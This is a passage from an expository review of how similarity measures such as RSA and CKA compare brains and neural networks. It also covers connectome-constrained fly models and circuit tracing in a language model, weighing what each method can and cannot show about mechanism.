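The balanced and colour-heavy systems hold the same information, since both distinguish all four stimuli, but their distances correlate at only about 0.59. The distances of the colour-heavy and colour-only systems correlate at about 0.99, although the colour-only system does not distinguish squares from circles. Colour accounts for nearly all the variation in the colour-heavy system's distances, so leaving out shape hardly changes the score. A researcher who chose the best model of the colour-heavy system by this score would therefore choose the colour-only system.

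The result also depends on how the researcher compares the distances. Kendall's tau-a, a common alternative to the ordinary correlation, uses only their order. To calculate it, the researcher takes every pair of distances, adds 1 if both systems put them in the same order, subtracts 1 if the orders are opposite, and adds nothing if either system has a tie. The researcher then divides the total by the number of pairs. The six distances make 15 pairs, and the colour-heavy system scores 8/15, or 0.53, with each of the other two systems, so the researcher could not use this measure to choose between those two.

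Showing only red shapes would have distinguished the colour-only system from the other two. All of its distances would have been zero, while the balanced and colour-heavy systems would have had the same distances as each other.

### What each measure ignores

Machine-learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let X be a table of one system's activity, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y be the same kind of table for the other system. In its simplest, linear form,

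CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The table YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, one from each system, and an entry is large if the two units rise and fall together. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the two terms in the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Although the formula is written in terms of units, Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing the two systems' tables of similarities between stimuli gives the same number, so CKA doesn't require matching units either.

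For the balanced and colour-heavy systems, the shape neurons add 1² to the numerator and the colour neurons add 3², so the result is 10 / (√2 × √82), or 0.78. The table below also includes linear regression, which measures how much of the first system's variation one can predict from weighted sums of the second system's units.

| First and second system | Correlation of distances | Kendall's tau-a | CKA | First predicted from second |
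|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, colour-heavy | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Colour-heavy, colour-only | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 90% |
| Balanced, colour-only | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 50% |

Only regression gives the top score to the two systems that hold the same information, but its score depends on the direction of prediction. Either of the other systems predicts the colour-only system perfectly, so if the brain region were the colour-only system, regression would not show that a model also codes shape.

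The scores differ because each measure ignores different things.

| Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Correlation of squared distances | Rotation of the patterns, overall strength of activity, a constant added to every distance |
| CKA | Rotation of the patterns, overall strength of activity |
| Linear regression | Any reversible linear change to the system used for the prediction |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any reversible linear change to either system |

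Rotating a network's activations mixes its units but preserves the distances between activation patterns. A rotation can turn a network with separate neurons for cats and cars into one in which a single neuron fires for both, and RSA and CKA score the two networks as identical. These methods therefore cannot show whether a network's neurons have interpretable functions.

A reversible linear change can also stretch some features more than others, as when the colour neuron's activity triples. CCA finds the weighted sums of units in each system that correlate best with each other, so it correctly gives the balanced and colour-heavy systems a perfect score. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure which ignores all such changes gives the same score to every system that has at least as many units as there are stimuli, if the stimuli produce independent patterns. This is because, with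 that many units, a linear change can turn one set of patterns into any other. Brain regions and network layers usually have many more units than an experimenter has pictures. Regression has a similar problem, which researchers reduce by testing its predictions on new stimuli.

Kornblith and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. SVCCA, a version of CCA that keeps only the strongest patterns of activity, was correct 15.1% of the time at best, not far above guessing. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well. The results are good evidence that CKA can match layers between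 copies of one design, but matching a brain region to a network of a very different design is harder.

### Agreement with the inferior temporal cortex

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) was an influential early test of deep networks. It compared 37 sets of model responses with activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT), which primates use to recognise objects. The brain data were human scans and recordings from monkey neurons, collected with nearly the same set of 96 pictures. Most of the models were older designs that had learned from no labelled images or from only 884, but one was a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

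Because the brain data are noisy, even a perfect model would not score 1. From the human scans, the researchers estimated that such a model would score between 0.26 and 0.48, a range known as the noise ceiling. They could not estimate a noise ceiling for the monkeys because they had data from only two animals. The scores below are values of Kendall's tau-a.

| Model responses | Human IT | Monkey IT |
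|---|---|---|
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Deep network, layer 8 (scores for each label) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Animate-or-inanimate readout | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Layers and category readouts, reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The deep network did better than the older models, and its score rose from the first layer to the seventh, but no layer reached the human noise ceiling. To reach it, the researchers trained three simple classifiers on the seventh layer to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They then fitted a weight for each layer and each classifier to the human data, using 88 pictures at a time and predicting the distances for the other eight.

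Because the combination reached the noise ceiling, these data cannot distinguish it from the true model. Data with more pictures or less noise might. The older models scored only 0.13 after similar treatment, so reweighting would not make just any model fit.

The animate-or-inanimate readout gives one number per picture, yet it matched human IT about as well as all of layer 7 did. A large part of the agreement between brain and network could therefore come from one broad division, much as colour dominated the scores of the colour-heavy system. That division was not the only source of agreement, because the models that sorted objects into categories best also agreed better with IT on distances within a category.

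Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte conclude that a model of IT probably needs training with labels that emphasise important categories. The deep network matched IT better than the older models did, but it also had a different design and had seen far more images, so the comparison cannot establish that the labels were the reason.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry

Nobody knows what similarity score a network and inferior temporal (IT) cortex would get if they worked in the same way. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing networks that solve the same task with each other, since they can inspect how those networks work.

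Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, did this with recurrent networks, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next. They combined four designs, two activation functions (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output), three sizes and four settings of a training penalty. They trained each combination from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

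In one task, a network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to remember the latest pulse on each, so there were 2³ = 8 possible combinations. The team looked for fixed points, states in which a network's activity stays the same until new input arrives. It found a stable fixed point for each combination, and these were arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered the activity from one corner to another after a pulse.

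The team compared the networks by diagramming each one's fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them. These diagrams were very similar across designs and activation functions, showing that the networks had learned much the same set of memory states. But SVCCA, which compares the geometry of the networks' activity, grouped them by design and activation function, and CKA gave similar results.

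In another task, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Trained networks with one activation function were on average more similar to untrained networks with the same function than to trained networks with the other function. The untrained networks could not do the task, so a high similarity score did not mean that two networks did the same thing.

Lindsay takes this as a reason to question whether comparing geometry helps to explain mechanisms. However, part of the agreement in the diagrams follows from the task, because a network that stores eight combinations as stable states has to have eight stable fixed points. The team could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points and discarded fewer than 10% for that reason. In the adding task, the fixed points still differed somewhat by activation function. Some designs also spread the running total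 over many more dimensions than others, although the basic strategy was the same.

Two systems can solve the same problem correctly with different representational geometries. A chip that stores numbers in binary changes four bits between 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) but only one between 0 (0000) and 8. A system that represents numbers by their size would put 7 and 8 close together and 0 far away, yet both systems can add. A low similarity score between them would correctly reflect a difference at Marr's middle level, which covers representation and procedure, but someone interested only in which problem they solve could ignore it.

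Maheswaranathan and colleagues mention that if representational geometry depends on a network's design, a close match between a network's geometry and a brain region's might be a clue to how that region is built.

### Picking out a known network

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can provide such clues. They replaced brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks whose designs they knew, and checked whether linear regression and CKA could identify the correct design among several candidates.

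The measures' success varied considerably and also depended on factors unrelated to the hidden network's design, such as the set of images. The scores were of limited use even for identifying broad features of a design. A ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain might therefore change with a new set of images, and the top-ranked network need not be the one built most like the brain.

This test was easier than a real one in two important ways. The experimenters could record the hidden network without biological noise, and they knew that one of the candidate networks had the right design, whereas a neuroscientist can't be sure that any candidate does.

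Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues explain in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that if two properties always occur together in the stimuli, a system that uses only one of them can get a high similarity score with a system that uses only the other. Suppose an animal recognises cats by their outline and a network recognises them by their fur. Cats in ordinary photographs have both, so both systems group them together. Pictures of cat outlines filled with elephant skin would distinguish the two systems, but the experimenter would have to think of including them.

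### Simple features and hidden ones

Training produces networks like the colour-heavy system. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report several features of each input. They designed the tasks so that each feature played a similar part in the network's behaviour, but the networks represented simple features much more strongly than complex ones. A simple feature here is one that a network can compute as a weighted sum of its inputs.

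Features also tended to be stronger if the network learned them earlier or if they were more common in the training data. The position in which the network had to report a feature also affected its strength. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues report that teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the order of learning did not explain all of it. They add that other groups have seen similar biases in larger models with more natural training data.

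RSA gives more weight to features that create large distances, so two networks may score high because they share an easy feature, even if only one has learned the hard feature. A low score is also ambiguous, because there may be several natural ways to represent a complex feature.

Two hypothetical networks must each answer "yes" if exactly one of two lights is on. One network has a neuron that is active when at least one light is on and another that is active when both are on, and it subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The other network has a neuron that is active when only the left light is on and another that is active when only the right light is on, and it adds their outputs.

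| Lights on | "At least one", "both" | "Only left", "only right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks always give the correct answer. In the subtracting network, the squared distance is 2 between no lights and both lights, and 0 between the left light alone and the right light alone. In the adding network, these two distances are swapped. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value.

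*Representation biases* gives a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The encrypted numbers look random, so the distances between them carry no useful information about the original numbers, yet the owner of the key can decrypt the correct answer. Brains presumably do not encrypt their activity this way. The example shows only that a system can carry out an orderly computation while its activity patterns look disorderly.

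### Noise, weights and better distances

Defenders of RSA can reply that the balanced and colour-heavy systems do differ, and that the score of 0.59 correctly reflects this. Kriegeskorte describes the dissimilarity matrix as a record of which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. On this view, the mistake is to treat a high score as proof that two systems hold the same information.

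Emphasis also has practical consequences in a noisy system. Suppose each neuron's activity varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who has to judge shape or colour from a single response, using the best possible rule, would then be right this often:

| System | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | 69% |
| Colour-heavy | 93% | 69% |
| Colour-only | 93% | 50% (guessing) |

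Noise hides colour more often in the balanced system than in the colour-heavy one, so the two no longer provide the same information in practice. Evidence suggests that distances matter in this way in real brains. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte cite studies in which people judged two images more similar when IT distinguished them less clearly, and in which people and monkeys confused such images more often.

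This defence is weaker for an ordinary artificial network, which usually has no noise. A later layer can multiply a faint feature by ten and use it as easily as a strong one. The same distance can therefore limit what a brain can distinguish without limiting the network compared with it.

Reweighting, which Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used on IT, deals with differences of emphasis more directly. Multiplying the colour part of the balanced system's squared distances by nine makes them identical to those of the colour-heavy system. Reweighting cannot add shape information to the colour-only system. But the colour-only system already scores 0.99, so the reweighted balanced system scores only 0.01 higher, which would be hard to detect in noisy data.

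Noise increases the measured distances between response patterns, so two stimuli that produce identical responses on average will appear to be some distance apart. If noise differs between stimuli, it can also change the order of the distances. The Kriegeskorte Lab and its collaborators published a software toolbox in 2025 that corrects for this by estimating each difference from separate repetitions of the experiment and multiplying the estimates together. Random errors in separate repetitions tend to cancel, so the estimated distance averages zero when the true distance is zero. The correction makes the dissimilarity matrix more accurate, but it does not help if the stimuli cannot distinguish between the models.

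### Images that make models disagree

Kriegeskorte himself now recommends choosing stimuli for that purpose. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he wrote with colleagues, he points out that researchers cannot use natural images to choose between models that perform equally well on them. He suggests generating "controversial" stimuli, images for which the models make different predictions, and showing them to people or animals.

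His example is handwritten digits. People and models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so the results favour no model. Researchers can produce an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. Suppose the first model predicts that 90% of people will answer "3" and the second predicts 10%. If people's answers are independent, each "3" multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by nine. Answering "3" to an ordinary 3 leaves the odds unchanged, because both models predict that everyone will recognise it.

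Controversial stimuli can only help a researcher choose among the models being compared, and the best of them may still be wrong. The stimuli can also look unlike anything an animal normally sees. If a model fails on such images, it may use the wrong procedure or just be less accurate outside the range of images it learned from. Even so, the approach addresses the weakness that Han and colleagues and Dujmović and colleagues found, because the researcher no longer depends on a convenient set of photographs to tell the models apart.

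Another approach looks for metamers, which are different images that produce the same response in a model. The red square and red circle are metamers for the colour-only system but not for the colour-heavy one, which reveals a difference that the correlation of 0.99 nearly hides. Researchers have to find metamers for each system and test them on the other, because any metamers for the colour-heavy system are also metamers for the colour-only system, and testing only those would not reveal the difference.

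*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that predict activity in the human visual cortex. It generates images that preserve the responses of several models from one family at once, then measures whether the responses of models from other families also stay the same. Earlier work found that images that produce the same responses in a network can be unrecognisable to people, and ordinary tests of neural prediction may miss this failure.

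Controlling neurons is a more demanding test of a model than predicting their activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues on models that had appeared to predict neural activity equally well. The team used each model to create series of images that should drive a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex to 11 chosen firing rates, some far outside its usual range, then recorded the neurons while showing the monkeys the images. The results revealed differences between the models that ordinary prediction scores had not shown.

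The task is harder because properties that occur together in photographs may not occur together in a generated image. If a neuron responds to curves, and curved objects in the photographs are often orange, a model that relies on orange may predict the neuron's responses well. But when researchers use that model to generate an image meant to raise the neuron's firing rate, the image will contain more orange and not necessarily more curves, and the neuron will not respond as predicted.

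Success at this task is strong evidence that a model has captured what makes a neuron fire. It does not show what the rest of the brain does with the neuron's activity, because the experimenter changes the image rather than the neuron. Finding that out would require a lesion, as with the bed unit in AlexNet.

Researchers can also make the comparison stricter without new images by limiting how many of a model's units they combine to predict each neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models can make identical predictions for every image but store the information in different forms. In its analysis of primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, a random model came close to a trained one only when the researchers could combine hundreds of its units, and the trained model was clearly better when they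 used only a few units per neuron. RSA cannot make this distinction because it doesn't identify which units carry the information.

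## From wiring diagrams to function in animals and artificial networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without using information about which units connect to which. A wiring diagram shows all of those connections, but it may still not show what a circuit does. For example, a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, fires if the sum of its active inputs is above a threshold, so when it fires depends on the threshold as well as the wiring.

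| Active inputs | Total | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| One | 1 | Silent | Fires |
| Both | 2 | Fires | Fires |

The unit computes "and" with a threshold of 1.5 and "or" with a threshold of 0.5, even though its wiring and connection strengths are the same in both cases. Brain maps omit thresholds because the electron microscope images they are made from show neurons and their synapses (the contacts through which they signal) but not how easily each neuron fires.

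A single recording could distinguish the "or" unit from the "and" unit. If an experimenter activates only one input, the "or" unit fires and the "and" unit stays silent. Activating both inputs wouldn't help, because both units would fire. According to Dhawan's *FlyHack* (2026), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed something similar for whole networks in 2025. A connectome alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

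An artificial network's file lists the thresholds too, so anyone can run the network exactly without knowing what procedure it follows. Simulating a system, predicting its activity and explaining it are therefore separate achievements. The 6502's netlist made it possible to simulate the chip perfectly and so predict every transistor's state, but Jonas and Kording still could not work out the chip's registers and adders from that information. A student who has read the textbook account can explain the chip without being able to predict the state of any particular transistor.

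### Forty years with the worm's map

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but it has not been enough to fully explain the animal. Recordings show that activity does not spread through the worm's nervous system as the anatomy predicts. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, attribute this partly to signals that travel outside synapses, which a wiring diagram omits.

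The map has still been useful. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a mathematical analysis of the worm's wiring that "rediscovered" several known circuits. But recognising a known circuit is easier than working out what an unfamiliar one does.

### The fly's visual system and a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used an assumption about what the circuit is for to infer what the connectome leaves out. They modelled the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the number of synapses between neurons, and gene-expression data indicated which connections excite and which inhibit. Nobody had measured how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage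 or the strength of a single synapse. Because neurons of the same type shared these values, the team had to find only 734 numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

To find them, the team trained the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any neural recordings. The team trained 50 copies and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the models' median response was correct for all 32. The T4 and T5 cells, which are the fly's known motion detectors, also detected motion in the models.

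Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening, but predicted the direction of motion poorly. Models trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect also did badly.

The model also offers an explanation for why a cell called T4c responds to bright edges moving upwards. In the best models, other cells quickly excite T4c from the middle of its field of view, and a type called Mi4 inhibits it from above after a delay. An edge moving up reaches the exciting cells first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. If the edge moves down, it triggers the inhibition first, and this cancels the excitation.

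Some of the 50 copies learned the reverse, with Mi4 responding to darkening and its counterpart on the other side, Mi9, to brightening, so T4c preferred downward motion. As in the threshold example, the same wiring produced opposite functions, but here in a realistic circuit. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed one, so the task hardly distinguished them. A recording from T4c would distinguish them and would also determine which predictions for Mi4 and Mi9 to keep.

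Dhawan's later analysis of all 50 copies shows how much the choice of copy matters. Each copy has eight subtypes of T4 and T5 cells, giving 400 preferred directions in total. Of these, 190 were within 45 degrees of those in real flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The copies with the lowest errors matched real flies better, but a claim about the fly based on one trained copy could easily be wrong.

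Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this approach should work. They built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, took only the wiring from each, and trained a new network with that wiring on the same task. When each unit connected to 10% of its possible partners, the activity of matching units in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was 0.38, because a denser network has more ways to do the task. When the researchers also supplied rough connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The results are encouraging for work on real brains, which are sparsely connected. However, the test was easier than modeling a real brain because the experimenters knew exactly which task each network had learned.

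### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues used no training at all. They simulated the fly's central brain, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same properties. A neuron's voltage *v* changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

Here V_rest is −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. Each time an input neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if that neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory, and then fades within a few milliseconds. The receiving neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must signal at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team adjusted only the 0.275 figure and took the rest from earlier measurements and models, and from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter.

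When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The team then tested predictions on living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were consistent with the results.

That percentage includes one large test in which Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types in turn and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model predicted that 11 would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the cell types, but always predicting "no" would have been right for about 87%. Without this test, Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84%.

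The best evidence is a prediction about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The simulation also predicted activity better than reading the wiring diagram by eye. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Someone looking at those counts would expect both groups to activate the cell. The model predicted that only the first would, and recordings matched the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, although nobody has tested that explanation in flies.

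The model's failures had identifiable causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model failed to predict that a neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis in real flies, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also did not capture the role of a neuron that appears to act through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out.

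### An untrained fly brain in a simulated body

The map behind that model did not include the nerve cord, which controls the legs. Two newer maps do, one of a female fly and one of a male. Januszewski and Jain (2026) described the male map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a network of 172,433 neurons. They kept all of Shiu and colleagues' values and did not train the network.

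After writing down what would count as success, they first tested 15 pathways with known functions. For comparison, they rewired the network at random while preserving the number and signs of each neuron's connections. Seven pathways worked in the original network but not in the rewired one. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's synapses.

Some failures revealed connections missing from the map. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, could not activate its motor neuron. In a real fly, the two neurons are also connected electrically, but the map does not show this connection. When the researchers added it by hand, the pathway worked.

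The team then put the network in a simulated body and let it search for the sources of odours in nine arenas with obstacles.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random | 18% |
| Real wiring, mushroom body lesioned | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The mushroom body is the fly's centre for learning about odours. The results show that navigation in this model depends on the measured wiring and on sensory feedback, but not that a real fly finds food the same way. Minnick and colleagues wrote the rules that convert odours into sensory neuron firing and leg neuron firing into steps. In their simulated body, extra drive to the legs on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas in a real fly the steering neuron that produces this drive turns the fly towards it.

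The simulated brain's activity also differed from a real fly's, with an odour activating 68% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells instead of 5 to 10%. To get close to the natural range, the team had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. One neuron, which makes nearly 23,000 synapses onto the Kenyon cells, inhibits them in flies, but the software had labelled it as excitatory. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, which is less than a twin of the living brain.

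### Shuffled wiring and unmeasured values

The comparison with a rewired network has its own weakness, because Shiu and colleagues tuned their one free parameter to the real wiring and used the same value for the rewired network. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examined how much this matters.

Suppose that with one set of values the real wiring scores 90% and a shuffled version 60%, and that with another set the scores are reversed. Neither wiring is better overall. But a researcher who adjusts the values until the real wiring works will choose the first set and find an advantage of 30 points. If the two wirings do equally well on average and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected false advantage is

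bias = σ (1 − ρ) λ

Here σ is the spread of scores across sets of values, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ measures how selective the researcher is. λ is about 0.8 if the researcher keeps the best half of the sets and 1.75 if the researcher keeps the best tenth. With a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the bias would be about 4 points in the first case and 9 in the second.

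Liu used a model that learned 60 odours in sequence to test two claims about the mushroom body: that learning benefits from separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and that it benefits from the exact wiring of the Kenyon cells' outputs. The table gives the model's accuracy with the real wiring minus its accuracy with a shuffled version, where accuracy ranges from 0 to 1.

| How the unmeasured values were chosen | Separate dopamine neurons | Kenyon cell outputs |
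|---|---|---|
| To suit the real wiring, then reused | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Separately for each wiring | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Separately, within limits set by measurements | +0.22 | −0.09 |

The dopamine claim held in every comparison, but the other claim reversed when the values had to agree with measurements. That claim depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging of flies suggests a share of about 44%, at which the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. The −0.09 therefore means that the model lacks something the fly has, and is not evidence that the fly's wiring is bad for learning. No comparison between wirings could have revealed that the model was missing something.

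The results also depend on how the wiring is shuffled. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the fly's visual wiring with four kinds of randomised network. The real wiring did better than the two that kept its total length and its mix of short and long connections, but worse than the two with more long connections, which let signals reach more neurons in fewer steps. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the real wiring at first learned faster than a random graph. Liu reports that this advantage disappeared when the networks started from the same random values and the random graph kept each neuron's number of connections. The experiment covered only the first few steps of training.

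### When training does the work

Training can produce impressive behaviour from almost any wiring. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a simulated brain steering a virtual body towards food. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a preprint on a project they had begun in December, in which they connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body and trained the resulting model to walk. Since a model with a worm's wiring can learn to do this, walking is no evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes the result as a caution about demonstrations like Eon's.

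Eon itself describes something more modest than an "uploaded" fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few neurons in the brain model signal turning, speed, grooming or feeding, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Shiu, who now works there, told The Transmitter that it is fair to say the model is not a full copy of a fly. The release of the male map in September prompted many amateur projects, including a simulated fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the projects with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

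The same caution applies to the mouse, whose brain wiring researchers have only partly mapped. The MICrONS project combined the wiring of a piece of visual cortex with recordings from nearly 12,000 of its excitatory neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes artificial networks whose starting weights and layout reflect this wiring. After training, these networks did better than ordinary ones on decision-making tasks. This suggests that cortical wiring is a good starting point for learning, but better task performance doesn't show that the networks can predict the activity of a mouse's neurons.

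### Reading a network without running it

A person can sometimes work out a cell's function directly from the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, traced which parts of the visual field feed into six cell types in the fly. The pattern suggested these cells detect the orientation of edges, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded in cats. Experiments can test this explanation. Seung's inference relied on decades of knowledge about what orientation detectors look like.

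Graph statistics need less prior knowledge. Researchers count each unit's connections, measure how many steps typically separate two units, and look for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. Such analyses show short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* also modelled the activity and instead found small groups of neurons with little effect on the rest.

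The threshold problem also applies to motifs. In one common motif, unit X connects to Z both directly and through Y, which adds a delay of one time step. If each connection onto Z has a weight of 1 and Z has a threshold of 1.5, Z fires only when X has been active for two steps in a row, so brief signals don't activate it. With a threshold of 0.5, Z responds at once and stays active for a step after X stops. A motif count would not distinguish the two circuits.

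For many artificial networks, an unweighted graph contains no information about what training achieved. In a fully connected layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer both before and after training. Counting only the strong weights does not solve this. If a unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights and threshold by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would leave the network's answers the same but change a map of the strong connections.

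### Tracing circuits and checking them

Circuit tracing combines a network's weights with its activity on a particular input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are easier to label, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

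When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum, and another determined its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the features represent the states.

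The team got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that their substitute network, run on its own, chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To match the original on a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms, but nobody knows what those terms represent. The method also takes as given which tokens the attention layers draw information from, so it cannot explain why they draw on those tokens.

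Nobody has a complete list of the important connections in Claude to compare with a traced circuit. Dhawan made such a list for the ten top-ranked copies of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model, which have 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to remove each in turn. Tracing methods for language models often use gradients to estimate the effects of removal more quickly. When Dhawan matched a gradient method to the type of removal, it found about 13 of the 20 most important classes.

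Even the correct ranking did not give a small circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the model's output still matched the true motion in at least six of eight clips. Meeting that threshold typically required 320 of the 604 connection classes, because connections that have little effect on their own matter in combination.

When Dhawan instead replaced each removed connection's signal with its average over the same clip, the averages carried information about the clip, so the supposedly disabled connections were still supplying the answer. This made the results look much better than before. Sets of four or five connections often reproduced the behaviour, but only 3 of the 16 successful sets contained any path from the eye to the output.

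The circuits also differed between copies, although all 50 had the same wiring and learned the same task. With T4 and T5 silenced, 40 of the 50 copies could handle at most two of the eight clips, while two copies could still handle six.

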